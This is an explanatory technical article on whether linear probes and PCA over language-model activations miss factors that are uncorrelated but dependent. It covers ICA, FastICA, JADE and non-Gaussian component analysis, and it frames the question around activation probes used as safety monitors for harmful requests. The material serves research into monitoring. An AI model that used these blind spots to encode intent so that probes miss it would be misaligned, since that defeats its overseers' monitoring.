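# Do linear probes and PCA miss factors that are uncorrelated but statistically dependent?

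## What do "uncorrelated" and "independent" mean for a model's activations?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network represents by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Two standard tools are the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most. Both rely largely on averages and on covariances, which measure the linear relationship between two quantities. But two quantities can have zero covariance even when one completely determines the other. Independent component analysis (ICA), a technique from signal processing, uses the structure that covariance leaves out. AI companies now use probes to catch dangerous requests, so it matters whether a model could represent a factor such as harmful intent in a form that these tools miss.

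### Activations and latent factors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it produces a vector called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and many interpretability researchers study what the position of that point means.

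What researchers hope to find there are latent factors: variables such as "this request is harmful" or "this text is in French" that the activation may encode, even though no single coordinate carries that label. (The ICA literature calls them sources.) The most popular guess about how networks store them is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view each factor has its own direction in the space, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each one scaled by how strongly its factor is present:

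x ≈ z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + z_k c_k

Here x is the activation, c₁ is the direction for the first factor, z₁ is that factor's value on this input, and so on. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example that a model could represent the word "Paris" as a sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing added for "baseball". Researchers generally suppose that a language model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. In that case the directions cannot all be at right angles, though they can be nearly so.

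In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to word embeddings from 2013, before it had this name. In those embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". They count 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and are fairly critical of how those papers use it. The strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute because any feature that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception.

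More usefully, they point out that evidence for one feature does not carry over to another feature, layer, model or dataset. They repeat the example of a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to tell white stones from black ones in its activations were only 62–75% accurate, while probes trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones on the same kind of model reached 99%. So whether the board is linearly represented depends on which description of the board we mean.

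The word "linear" also has several meanings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can read the concept off the activations, adding a vector to the activations can steer the model's output, and the activations are an additive mixture of concept directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns against the common assumption that these properties occur together, because a classifier may separate the classes of a concept even when the concept has no consistent direction that anyone could use to manipulate it. The distinction matters here because ICA assumes an additive mixture, while a linear probe tests only whether a concept is readable.

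### Covariance, independence and the gap between them

Take two variables X and Y, and write E for the average over all inputs. Their covariance is

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]

and X and Y are uncorrelated when this is zero. Dividing the covariance by the variance of X gives the slope of the best straight line for predicting Y from X, so "uncorrelated" means that the best straight line is flat. The average runs over some particular set of inputs. Two factors in a model can therefore be uncorrelated on one collection of prompts and correlated on another, with no change to the model at all.

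Independence is a much stronger condition. X and Y are independent when their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, p(x, y) = p(x)p(y), so that learning the value of one gives no information whatever about the other. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, derive a consequence that makes the gap easy to see. If X and Y are independent, then for any two functions g and h,

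E[g(X)h(Y)] = E[g(X)]E[h(Y)]

Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero. Independence also requires zero covariance between every function g of one variable and every function h of the other, including squares, cubes and absolute values. So independent variables are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated variables can still be dependent.

The smallest useful counterexample starts with a variable s that has a standard normal distribution, meaning a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let t = s² − 1, where subtracting 1 just gives t a mean of zero. Then

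Cov(s, t) = E[s(s² − 1)] = E[s³] − E[s] = E[s³] = 0

The last step holds because the bell curve is symmetric, so each positive value of s³ cancels with an equally likely negative one. *Covariance and Correlation Lecture Notes*, from Pomona College, gets zero both by this symmetry argument and by integrating. So s and t are uncorrelated, even though s determines t exactly. For example, t is 3 when s is 2, and −1 when s is 0. Plotted against each other, s and t form a parabola, and the best straight line through it is flat.

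For example, a model might represent s, the tone of a message from hostile to friendly, and t, how emotionally charged the message is in either direction. Tone and charge would have zero covariance if charged messages were friendly as often as hostile. They would still be related, because strongly hostile and strongly friendly messages are both highly charged.

Detecting the dependence between s and t requires a higher-order moment, which is the average of a product of three or more variables, repeats allowed. Covariance is second-order because it multiplies only two. The third-order moment E[s·s·t] equals E[s⁴] − E[s²] = 3 − 1 = 2. If s and t were independent, it would equal E[s²]E[t] = 1 × 0 = 0, so the nonzero value shows that they are dependent.

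There is one important family of variables for which none of this arises. A jointly Gaussian distribution is completely specified by its means and covariances, so it has no further structure for a higher-order moment to find. For two such variables with mean zero and zero covariance, the density is

p(x, y) = constant × exp(−x²/2σ_x² − y²/2σ_y²)

where σ_x² and σ_y² are the two variances. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so this density splits into one part that involves only x and another that involves only y. That is the definition of independence. As Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, puts it, only in the non-Gaussian case is independence anything more than uncorrelatedness.

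Two uncorrelated variables must be independent if they are jointly Gaussian, but not if each is merely Gaussian on its own. *A Rant About Uncorrelated Normal Random Variables* (Rosenthal, 2005) reports that when doctoral students were given a question on this, none got it right. For example, take a standard normal X and toss a coin, then let Y = X on heads and Y = −X on tails. Each variable is normal and their covariance is zero, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. They are not jointly Gaussian, since X + Y would then be normal, and a normal variable can't be exactly zero half the time.

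Many of the factors people care about in a language model cannot be Gaussian. Whether a request is harmful, for example, is a yes/no variable. We therefore can't assume that uncorrelated factors in the activations are independent, as they would be if they were jointly Gaussian. The remaining dependence may still be too small to matter. Shlens's *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) advises asking how prominent higher-order correlations are in the data, because PCA may be enough when they are small.

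### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the linear probe as a diagnostic, a way of seeing what each layer of a network contributes. They found that classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier at deeper layers. The recipe has changed little. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe it for the task of spotting requests for help with cyberattacks. They collect prompts and label each one 1 (an attack) or 0 (benign), run the prompts through the language model, and save the activations at one layer near the middle. In the plain linear version the probe averages the activations over all the tokens of a prompt to get a vector x̄, and its score is

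w·x̄ + b

which is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. A squashing function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. Training consists of adjusting w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a loss that punishes confident wrong answers most heavily. The language model itself stays as it was.

A probe used as a safety monitor runs while the model handles real traffic, and a score above a threshold triggers an intervention. A low threshold catches more attacks but also stops more innocent users, so the choice of threshold matters nearly as much as the probe. Probes are attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so they add little cost. A second language model that checks every exchange could double the cost, as Kramár and colleagues point out. They found that consulting the second model only when the probe was unsure worked better than using that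 model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, puts a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe and a small separate classifier together could resist attacks better than that classifier alone, for a hundredth of the compute. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that developers can retrain a small probe with little compute whenever the underlying model changes.

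Some monitors of this sort are nonlinear. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one that scores every token and carries a memory of earlier ones. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Without the memory and the nonlinear processing of the activations, their design reduces to a linear probe. Kramár and colleagues also came to prefer nonlinear designs, partly because simple averaging works poorly when a very long prompt contains a few harmful tokens. That problem comes from combining tokens and would arise whether or not any two factors were uncorrelated.

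A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations in a readable form, but not that the model uses it to produce its answer. Lee and colleagues treat the model's use of the information as a separate claim that needs separate experiments.

### How PCA works

PCA needs no labels. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) illustrates it with three cameras filming a ball on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so every frame has six measurements, although the ball moves along only one line. To find that line, PCA subtracts the mean of each measurement and computes the covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each measurement on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other along which the data are uncorrelated.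 Each component's eigenvalue is the variance of the data in that direction, and the component with the largest eigenvalue corresponds to the line of the spring. The procedure is the same for a language model, with activations in place of camera readings and thousands of coordinates instead of six.

The ranking assumes that directions with large variance are the interesting ones, which Shlens calls a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. He also says that PCA removes only second-order dependencies. His example of a failure is a passenger on a Ferris wheel, whose position depends on a single angle that PCA does not recover.

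### Three questions that are easy to merge

A method is covariance-based if its answer depends on the data only through means and covariances, so it returns the same answer for any two datasets that share them. PCA is covariance-based. So is a linear probe fitted by least squares, if the label is counted as another variable. Its weights are w = C⁻¹k, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and k lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. The probes in the monitoring papers mostly minimise cross-entropy, which depends on more than means and covariances, so they are not strictly covariance-based even when their score is a weighted sum. This matters less than the fact that a labelled probe can use the covariances in k, which have no equivalent in PCA.

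This is why it is risky to infer from "covariance cannot recover the sources" that linear probes miss uncorrelated factors. The inference moves from a problem without labels to one with labels, and "uncorrelated" means something different in each. There are three different problems here.

Suppose a researcher has many unlabeled activations and believes they are an additive mixture of hidden factors. ICA was built to find the directions of that mixture, c₁, c₂ and so on. Can the covariances alone determine them?

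Suppose the researcher has labels for the factor of interest, such as a few thousand prompts marked harmful or harmless. Whether a linear probe trained on those labels fails depends on the covariance between the label and the coordinates of the activation. This is separate from whether harmfulness is correlated with some other factor.

A team may also have labels for the wrong factor. For example, it may have a good probe for tone (s in the earlier example) but want to know about emotional charge (t), for which it has no labels or probe. How much the team can learn about t from the score for s depends on how the two factors are related, so it matters whether they are independent or merely uncorrelated.

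## What does independent component analysis recover that covariance cannot?

Without labels, the covariance of activations determines the directions of the hidden factors only up to a rotation. ICA finds that rotation from higher-order moments, provided the factors are independent.

### The model

Hyvärinen and Oja introduce ICA with a room in which two people talk at once while two microphones record them. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the two voices, and the weights depend on how far it is from each speaker. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. In general form the model is

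x = As

where x is the vector of observed numbers, s is the vector of sources and A is an unknown matrix, the mixing matrix. Each column of A is the direction along which one source enters the data. This is the same sum as in the linear representation hypothesis, with the directions c₁, c₂ and so on as the columns of A and the factor values as the entries of s.

Basic ICA assumes that the sources are independent, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that there is no noise. It also assumes that the mixing matrix A is square and invertible, so there are exactly as many sources as observed numbers. A language model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions violates this condition, so the ICA model is at best an approximation for its activations.

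If A is invertible, then s = A⁻¹x, so every source is a weighted sum of the observed coordinates, like a linear probe's score. The difficulty is finding these weights without labels.

### Whitening leaves a rotation open

The first step is to centre the data by subtracting the mean of each coordinate, so that the sources can have mean zero too. Next comes a convention about scale. Because A and s are both unknown, doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged, so we may as well give every source a variance of one. The covariance matrix of the sources is then the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the covariance matrix of the data is

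C = E[xxᵀ] = A E[ssᵀ] Aᵀ = AAᵀ

The covariances determine the product AAᵀ, but many different matrices have the same product. If R is a rotation, then RRᵀ = I and

(AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

So AR fits the covariances exactly as well as A does, although its columns point in other directions.

Whitening makes the remaining freedom easier to see. PCA supplies the eigenvectors of C, which we can put in the columns of a matrix V, and the eigenvalues, which we can put on the diagonal of a matrix D. Projecting the data onto the eigenvectors and dividing each coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue gives

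u = D^(−1/2)Vᵀx

The coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have variance one. The mixture is now u = Bs, where BBᵀ = I, so B is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror flip. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate this with two independent, uniformly distributed sources whose joint values fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns it back into a square tilted at an unknown angle.

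Rotating the whitened data by any R leaves the covariance matrix unchanged, since R I Rᵀ = I, so means and covariances alone cannot determine the angle. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, call this the rotational invariance of PCA, which the stronger requirement of independence removes.

With n coordinates, A has n² unknown entries, but a covariance matrix gives only n(n+1)/2 distinct numbers because it is symmetric, which leaves n(n−1)/2 unknowns. With two coordinates, the one remaining unknown is the angle of the tilted square. With 4,096 coordinates, a plausible size for an activation, about 8.4 million unknowns remain.

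PCA returns a definite set of directions only by adding a constraint of its own. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) points out that these directions are always orthogonal. PCA finds the columns of A if they are orthogonal and have different lengths, but we can't tell from the covariances whether A meets these conditions.

### Gaussian sources and Comon's theorem

Higher-order moments can supply the missing rotation unless the sources are Gaussian. The density of two independent Gaussian sources after whitening is

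p(u₁, u₂) = constant × exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is perfectly round. Whichever way we rotate it, the new coordinates are again two independent Gaussian variables, so every angle gives a valid answer to the ICA problem. More data wouldn't help, since the full distribution contains no trace of the original axes.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can still recover every source when one of them is Gaussian. It identifies the directions of the non-Gaussian sources, and the one remaining direction belongs to the Gaussian source. If several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian ones, but it cannot determine the rotation among the Gaussian ones.

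By Comon's theorem, if x = As, where A is invertible and the sources in s are independent with at most one of them Gaussian, then the distribution of x determines A up to the order and scale of its columns. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) notes that this result follows from the older Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By that theorem, if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then any variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

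Now suppose two different rotations of the whitened data both produce independent components, s and y. Then y = Qs for some rotation Q. If Q does more than reorder the sources and flip their signs, some source appears in two of the y's. The rows of Q for those two y's are at right angles, so the products of their matching entries add up to zero. A single shared source would leave only one nonzero product, so the two y's must share at least two sources. Those shared sources are then Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one source is.

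The theorem leaves the order, scale and sign of the sources undetermined. Fixing each source's variance at one settles the scale but not the sign, because negating both a source and its column of the mixing matrix gives the same data. In a language model, ICA might return a direction for harmful intent, but the researcher would have to examine the inputs that score high or low on it to learn what it represents and which end is harmful.

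Comon's theorem also concerns the exact distribution, not a finite sample. Estimating higher-order moments from a sample can be difficult when there are many dimensions.

### Two sources of plus or minus one

Take two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and plotted together they give the four corners of a square. Now rotate the square by 45 degrees:

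x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2
x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

The four points are now at (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). The covariance of the mixtures is

E[x₁x₂] = E[s₁² − s₂²]/2 = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

and each mixture still has variance 1. The covariance matrix is the identity, exactly as it was for the sources. For PCA all directions have the same variance, so there is nothing to rank.

Yet the mixtures are strongly dependent. Exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is zero on every draw, so E[x₁²x₂²] = 0. If they were independent, this expectation would be E[x₁²]E[x₂²] = 1. Hyvärinen and Oja use the same arrangement of four points, scaled closer to the origin, as their example of variables that are uncorrelated but not independent.

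To find the angle from the data we need a quantity that changes under rotation, and excess kurtosis is one. For a variable y with mean zero it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])²

which is zero for a Gaussian. For a source that is always +1 or −1 it is 1 − 3 = −2. Kurtosis has two convenient properties. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by a constant a multiplies its kurtosis by a⁴. Looking at the data along a direction at angle t from the s₁ axis gives y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t, so

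kurt(y) = −2(cos⁴ t + sin⁴ t)

| Angle from the s₁ axis | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −2 |
| 15° | 1 | −1.75 |
| 30° | 1 | −1.25 |
| 45° | 1 | −1 |
| 60° | 1 | −1.25 |
| 75° | 1 | −1.75 |
| 90° | 1 | −2 |

The variance is the same in every direction, while the kurtosis is furthest from zero exactly at the two true axes. A researcher who had only the four rotated points could turn the axes until the kurtosis reached −2 and would then have recovered s₁ and s₂, apart from their order and signs. (Labels would make this unnecessary. The covariances of x₁ and x₂ with a label for s₁ are both 1/√2, and those are the weights that give s₁.)

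The pattern in the table is general. By the central limit theorem, mixtures, which are sums of independent sources, tend to be closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* (Cardoso, 2003) gives the exact relation in terms of mutual information, which measures how strongly variables depend on each other and is zero only when they are independent. Under linear transformations, mutual information splits into a term for correlation and a term for non-Gaussianity. Whitening removes the correlation, and rotating the whitened data cannot bring it back, so the rotation that makes the components as independent as possible is the one that makes them as non-Gaussian as possible. In the example, x₁ and x₂ have zero covariance but share one bit of mutual information, while s₁ and s₂ share none.

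Kurtosis is only one measure of non-Gaussianity, and it has a blind spot that matters for yes/no factors. If such a factor is true for a fraction p of the inputs, its excess kurtosis after scaling to variance one is

1/(p(1−p)) − 6

The excess kurtosis of a two-valued factor that is present with probability p is −2 when p is one half and about 95 when p is 1%, so a rare factor has a very distinctive direction. But it is zero when p is about 21%. Comon's theorem still covers this case, because a variable with two values is never Gaussian, but a method that relies on kurtosis alone would miss that direction, while the third moment would reveal it. Hyvärinen and Oja's main objection to kurtosis is instead that a few extreme and possibly erroneous data points can dominate the estimate.

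### FastICA

With two coordinates we can try every angle, but with thousands we need a procedure that moves towards the right directions. FastICA, the best-known one, starts from a random unit vector w and repeats two operations on the whitened data u:

w ← E[u g(wᵀu)] − E[g′(wᵀu)] w
w ← w/‖w‖

Here g is a nonlinear function chosen in advance, g′ is its derivative, and the averages are taken over the data. The loop stops when w no longer changes direction, except possibly for its sign. Hyvärinen and Oja derive the step from Newton's method for finding the maximum or minimum of a measure of non-Gaussianity, with one simplification that avoids inverting a matrix.

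The choice g(y) = y³ corresponds to kurtosis, and the first operation becomes

w ← E[u(wᵀu)³] − 3w

What this does is clearest in terms of the sources. Let q_i be the weight that the current w gives to source i, so that wᵀu = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ and so on. If we multiply out the cube and use independence, most terms vanish, and the step reduces to

q_i ← kurt(s_i) × q_i³

Each step cubes the weights. Since the weights are at most 1 in size, cubing shrinks the small ones much more than the large ones, and after rescaling, one source soon has nearly all the weight. With the two ±1 sources, a direction that starts 30 degrees from the s₁ axis is 10.9 degrees away after one step, 0.4 after two and about 0.00002 after three. These figures assume exact averages; a finite sample would limit the accuracy. A direction that starts at exactly 45 degrees would stay there, since both weights are equal, but a random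 start almost never lands on that angle.

FastICA finds further sources by repeating the process while keeping each new vector orthogonal to those already found. This works because B is a rotation, so the source directions in the whitened data are orthogonal even if the columns of A are not. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend choosing a g that grows more slowly than a cube, such as the hyperbolic tangent, because it is less sensitive to extreme values.

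Vigário and colleagues recorded the brain's magnetic field on 122 channels while a person blinked, moved their eyes and clenched their teeth, with a digital watch a metre from the recording helmet. FastICA found separate components for the jaw muscles, the eye movements, the blinks and the heartbeat, and, after the researchers had filtered out slow signals, another for the watch. This is good evidence that the method works on real mixtures, but the case is a favourable one. A watch and a heart are physically separate, which gives us good reason to expect their signals to be independent. We have no comparable reason to expect tone and harmfulness to be independent in a language model.

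### JADE

JADE, which Cardoso and Souloumiac introduced in 1993, looks for all the sources at once. It works with fourth-order cumulants. For variables with mean zero these are

cum(a, b, c, d) = E[abcd] − E[ab]E[cd] − E[ac]E[bd] − E[ad]E[bc]

The subtracted terms equal the fourth moment of jointly Gaussian variables with the same covariances, so the cumulant is the part of the fourth moment that covariance cannot account for. When all four variables are the same, the cumulant equals the excess kurtosis. When the four are copies of two independent variables, it is zero.

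For independent sources, the only nonzero fourth-order cumulants are the kurtoses of the individual sources. Mixtures also have nonzero cross-cumulants, which involve more than one variable. In the example, cum(x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂) = 0 − 1 = −1 for the mixtures, while cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂) = 1 − 1 = 0 for the sources. JADE searches for the rotation that brings all the cross-cumulants as close to zero as possible.

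It does this with ordinary matrices. As the 2001 textbook by Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja explains, we can take any matrix M with entries m_kl and use it to form a weighted sum of cumulants,

F(M)_ij = Σ m_kl cum(u_i, u_j, u_k, u_l)

where the sum runs over k and l. If the ICA model holds, the correct rotation makes F(M) diagonal, whatever M is. JADE computes F(M) for several choices of M and looks for one rotation that makes all the results as nearly diagonal as possible.

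One matrix M may not be enough to find the sources. In the example, if M is the identity matrix, F(M) is −2 times the identity. This is diagonal at every angle, so, like the covariance matrix, it doesn't identify the source directions. If M has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, F(M) has zeros on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, and its eigenvectors lie along the source directions, at 45 degrees to the x axes. FOBI, an older and very fast method, uses only the identity matrix, and it fails whenever the sources have equal kurtosis.

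The number of cumulants grows as the fourth power of the number of coordinates, so the full table for an activation with 4,096 coordinates would have about 280 trillion entries. For this reason, the textbook recommends JADE only for small problems.

### When the true sources are dependent

ICA assumes that the true sources are independent, so it does not search for factors that are uncorrelated but dependent. In the example of the rotated square, the uncorrelated but dependent variables are x₁ and x₂, the mixtures at the wrong rotation. ICA uses their dependence as the sign that the rotation is wrong.

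Because ICA assumes that the factors are independent, it can return the wrong directions when they are not. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are a model's real factors, one for temperature (positive for hot, negative for cold) and the other for size (positive for big, negative for small). If every text in the collection is about exactly one of these, the other factor is zero, and the data are the same four points as before. ICA would return the directions at 45 degrees, one of which separates "hot or big" from "cold or small". These two components would be perfectly independent, so nothing in the output would suggest a mistake, but they would not be the factors that the model uses.

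The earlier pair of tone, s, and emotional charge, t = s² − 1, also breaks the assumption, because s determines t. If we scale t to variance one, the excess kurtosis at angle θ from s towards t is 12(1 − cos⁴ θ). It rises from 0 at s to 12 at t, so a search for the largest kurtosis would find charge and leave tone as the remaining direction. ICA recovers both factors in this case, though Comon's theorem does not guarantee this.

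Mesters and Zwiernik describe a more common kind of dependence, in which several sources share a fluctuating scale. Each source is s_i = τη_i, where the η_i are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and τ is a positive random variable that multiplies all of them. In finance τ could be the volatility of the whole market. In a language model it might be the intensity of a passage, if that strengthened several factors together. The sources are uncorrelated, but

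E[s_i²s_j²] = E[τ⁴], while E[s_i²]E[s_j²] = (E[τ²])²

and these are equal only if τ is constant. If the η_i are Gaussian, the situation is hopeless. The cloud of points is perfectly round, so its axes are lost for the same reason as with Gaussian sources, even though each source on its own has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja note in their textbook that most data have no exactly independent components, but that an ICA algorithm will still return the least dependent or most non-Gaussian directions it can find. These directions may be interesting in their own right. A simple test for independence is to compute the correlations between the squares of the components, which are zero if the components are independent. This test detects a shared scale, but the mistaken temperature and size components would pass it.

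### Methods that allow some dependence

Multidimensional ICA relaxes the assumption by requiring independence only between groups of sources. Sources within a group may depend on each other in any way. It estimates the subspace of each group, but in general the axes within a subspace remain undetermined. For some features that is no loss. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the natural target is the plane of the circle, and no pair of axes within it is special. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies how far the mixing matrix is identifiable under this kind of assumption.

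Independent subspace analysis is a version of this idea that is easier to compute. It assumes that the density within each group depends only on the distance from the origin. It measures a group's activity on an input by summing the squares of the group's coordinates, so the sources in a group can be active together while their signs vary freely. A related method, topographic ICA, replaces separate groups with overlapping neighbourhoods. It arranges the components on a map so that those with strong higher-order dependence are near each other.

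Other researchers keep single sources but weaken the independence assumed between them. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) find that this assumption can be weakened as far as pairwise mean independence, where knowing one source may change the spread of another but not its average. Sources with a shared scale satisfy this condition when the η_i are independent. In simulations with pairwise mean independent sources, requiring full independence could make the estimates worse, while requiring only mean independence gave more stable estimates.

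If the sources are assumed only to be mean independent, being non-Gaussian is no longer enough. To identify the directions from fourth-order cumulants, the sources, scaled to variance one, must all have different kurtoses. The four-point example shows why this stricter condition is needed. The pair s₁ and s₂ is mean independent, and so is the rotated pair x₁ and x₂, so the weaker assumption alone cannot distinguish the temperature and size factors from their mixtures.

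Ribot and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition of this type is enough. If mean independence fails for just one source given one other, the cumulants of any single order generally no longer determine the directions. It fails for tone and charge because knowing the tone fixes the charge, even though knowing the charge doesn't change the average tone. Separating such sources with a guarantee requires more information about them. In *Informed Separation of Dependent Sources Using Joint Matrix Decomposition*, Boudjellal, Abed-Meraim and colleagues assume that the form of the dependence is known. They look for a transformation that gives the matrices the corresponding non-diagonal pattern, whereas methods like JADE try to make them diagonal.

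## How hard is it to find a few non-Gaussian directions in many dimensions?

ICA is meant to separate all the sources, but it cannot separate Gaussian ones from each other, and an activation with thousands of coordinates may have many directions that look Gaussian. Non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA) is used to find only the few directions that are not Gaussian. A modest number of samples contains enough information to find them, but every efficient method that tolerates noise seems to need far more.

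### The model

Suppose the data are already whitened and have n coordinates. NGCA assumes that the space contains a small hidden subspace E. The part of each data point inside E has some non-Gaussian distribution, while the part at right angles to E is standard Gaussian and independent of the part inside. The task is to find E from samples. In the simplest case E is a single direction v, and

x = a v + g

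where the number a follows a non-Gaussian distribution A with mean 0 and variance 1, and g is standard Gaussian in the other n − 1 directions.

The main difference from ICA is that the components inside E don't have to be independent. For example, tone and emotional charge fit NGCA if everything else is Gaussian noise, and E is then the plane that contains both directions. As with multidimensional ICA, NGCA finds only the plane, not the axes within it.

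Blanchard and co-authors formulated the problem in 2006. Many of the methods for solving it belong to an older family called projection pursuit (Goyal and Shetty, 2018, *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods*). These methods project the data onto one direction at a time, score how interesting the result looks, and adjust the direction to improve the score. FastICA also works this way.

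A search that scores one direction at a time could find charge but could not distinguish tone from thousands of other Gaussian directions, because tone is exactly Gaussian on its own. Goyal and Shetty rule out such cases by assuming that every direction in E differs from a Gaussian in one of its first few moments. Among distributions with variance one, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so their algorithm uses gradient descent to find a direction of maximum entropy, removes it, and repeats until only E is left. This recovers the whole subspace in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows as a fixed power of n rather than exponentially.

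### Reweighted PCA

*Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Tan and Vershynin, 2017) gives a simpler algorithm. PCA cannot single out any direction in whitened data, so the algorithm weights the samples unequally and then runs PCA again.

Each sample gets the weight e^(−α‖x‖²), where α is a small positive number, so points far from the origin count for less. The algorithm then computes the weighted covariance matrix

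Φ = E[e^(−α‖x‖²) x xᵀ] / E[e^(−α‖x‖²)]

In a Gaussian direction, the weighting shrinks the variance from 1 to exactly 1/(1 + 2α). In a non-Gaussian direction, the variance may shrink by a different amount. So the algorithm keeps the eigenvectors of Φ whose eigenvalues differ from 1/(1 + 2α) by more than a chosen tolerance. With exact averages, these eigenvectors all lie in E, and with enough samples they lie close to it.

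If the data's coordinate a along a direction v is always +1 or −1, then a² is 1 for every sample, so the weight doesn't depend on a and the variance along v stays at 1. With α = 0.1, every other direction has variance 0.83, so v has the largest variance.

The method also finds tone. For small α, the weighted variance is about 1 − 2α in the Gaussian directions, 1 − 6α along tone and 1 − 18α along charge (scaled to variance one). Messages with an extreme tone also have an extreme charge, which puts them further from the origin than tone alone would, so they lose more weight. Because the weights depend on the whole vector, the algorithm can use a dependence that isn't visible along any single direction.

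In a few contrived cases, Φ has the same eigenvalues as it would for Gaussian data, even though the data are not Gaussian. For example, suppose every data point lies on one of the coordinate axes, all the axes are equally likely, and the distances from the origin follow the same distribution as for a Gaussian. Then, by symmetry, all the eigenvalues of Φ equal the Gaussian value. To handle such cases, Tan and Vershynin compute a second matrix from pairs of independent samples x and x′, with weights e^(−α x·x′), and look for unusual eigenvalues in it too. They prove that at least one of the two matrices has unusual eigenvalues whenever the data are not Gaussian.

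The algorithm's guarantee for finite samples is weaker than one would like. If the non-Gaussian part has no heavy tails, the algorithm finds at least one direction in E from a number of samples polynomial in n, but the degree of the polynomial grows with the order of the first moment that differs from a Gaussian's.

### Samples in principle and in practice

The first six moments of a standard Gaussian are 0, 1, 0, 3, 0 and 15. Let k be the order of the lowest moment at which A differs from the Gaussian. A yes/no factor that is true for 10% of inputs, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has a nonzero third moment, so k = 3. A fair ±1 variable has moments 0, 1, 0, 1, so k = 4. A variable that is 0 two thirds of the time and otherwise +√3 or −√3 with equal probability matches the Gaussian for five moments, but its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15, so k = 6.

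With unlimited computing time, k hardly affects how many samples we need. We could project the data onto every direction in a fine grid and check whether each result looks Gaussian. According to *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024), about n samples are enough for this under mild conditions on A. But the number of directions in the grid grows exponentially with n.

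No test can be reliable with far fewer than n samples, either. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that a reliable test needs at least about n/(8χ²) samples. Here χ² is the chi-squared distance between A and a Gaussian, which is the integral of A's squared density divided by the Gaussian density, minus 1. For n = 4,096 and χ² = 1, a reliable test needs at least about 500 samples.

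Efficient algorithms are another matter. Given well over n^(k/2) samples, a spectral method, which finds the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the kth moments, recovers v in polynomial time. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| First moment that differs (k) | Example of A | Samples with unlimited computing | Samples for the spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
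| 3 | Yes/no factor, true for 10% of inputs | about 4,100 | 262,000 |
| 4 | +1 or −1, equally likely | about 4,100 | 17 million |
| 6 | 0 two thirds of the time, otherwise ±√3 | about 4,100 | 69 billion |

The higher moments contain the information that covariance lacks, but each further moment that A shares with a Gaussian multiplies the number of activations needed by √n, which is 64 here. At two bytes per number, 17 million activations would take up about 137 gigabytes, which is manageable, but 69 billion would take up 563 terabytes.

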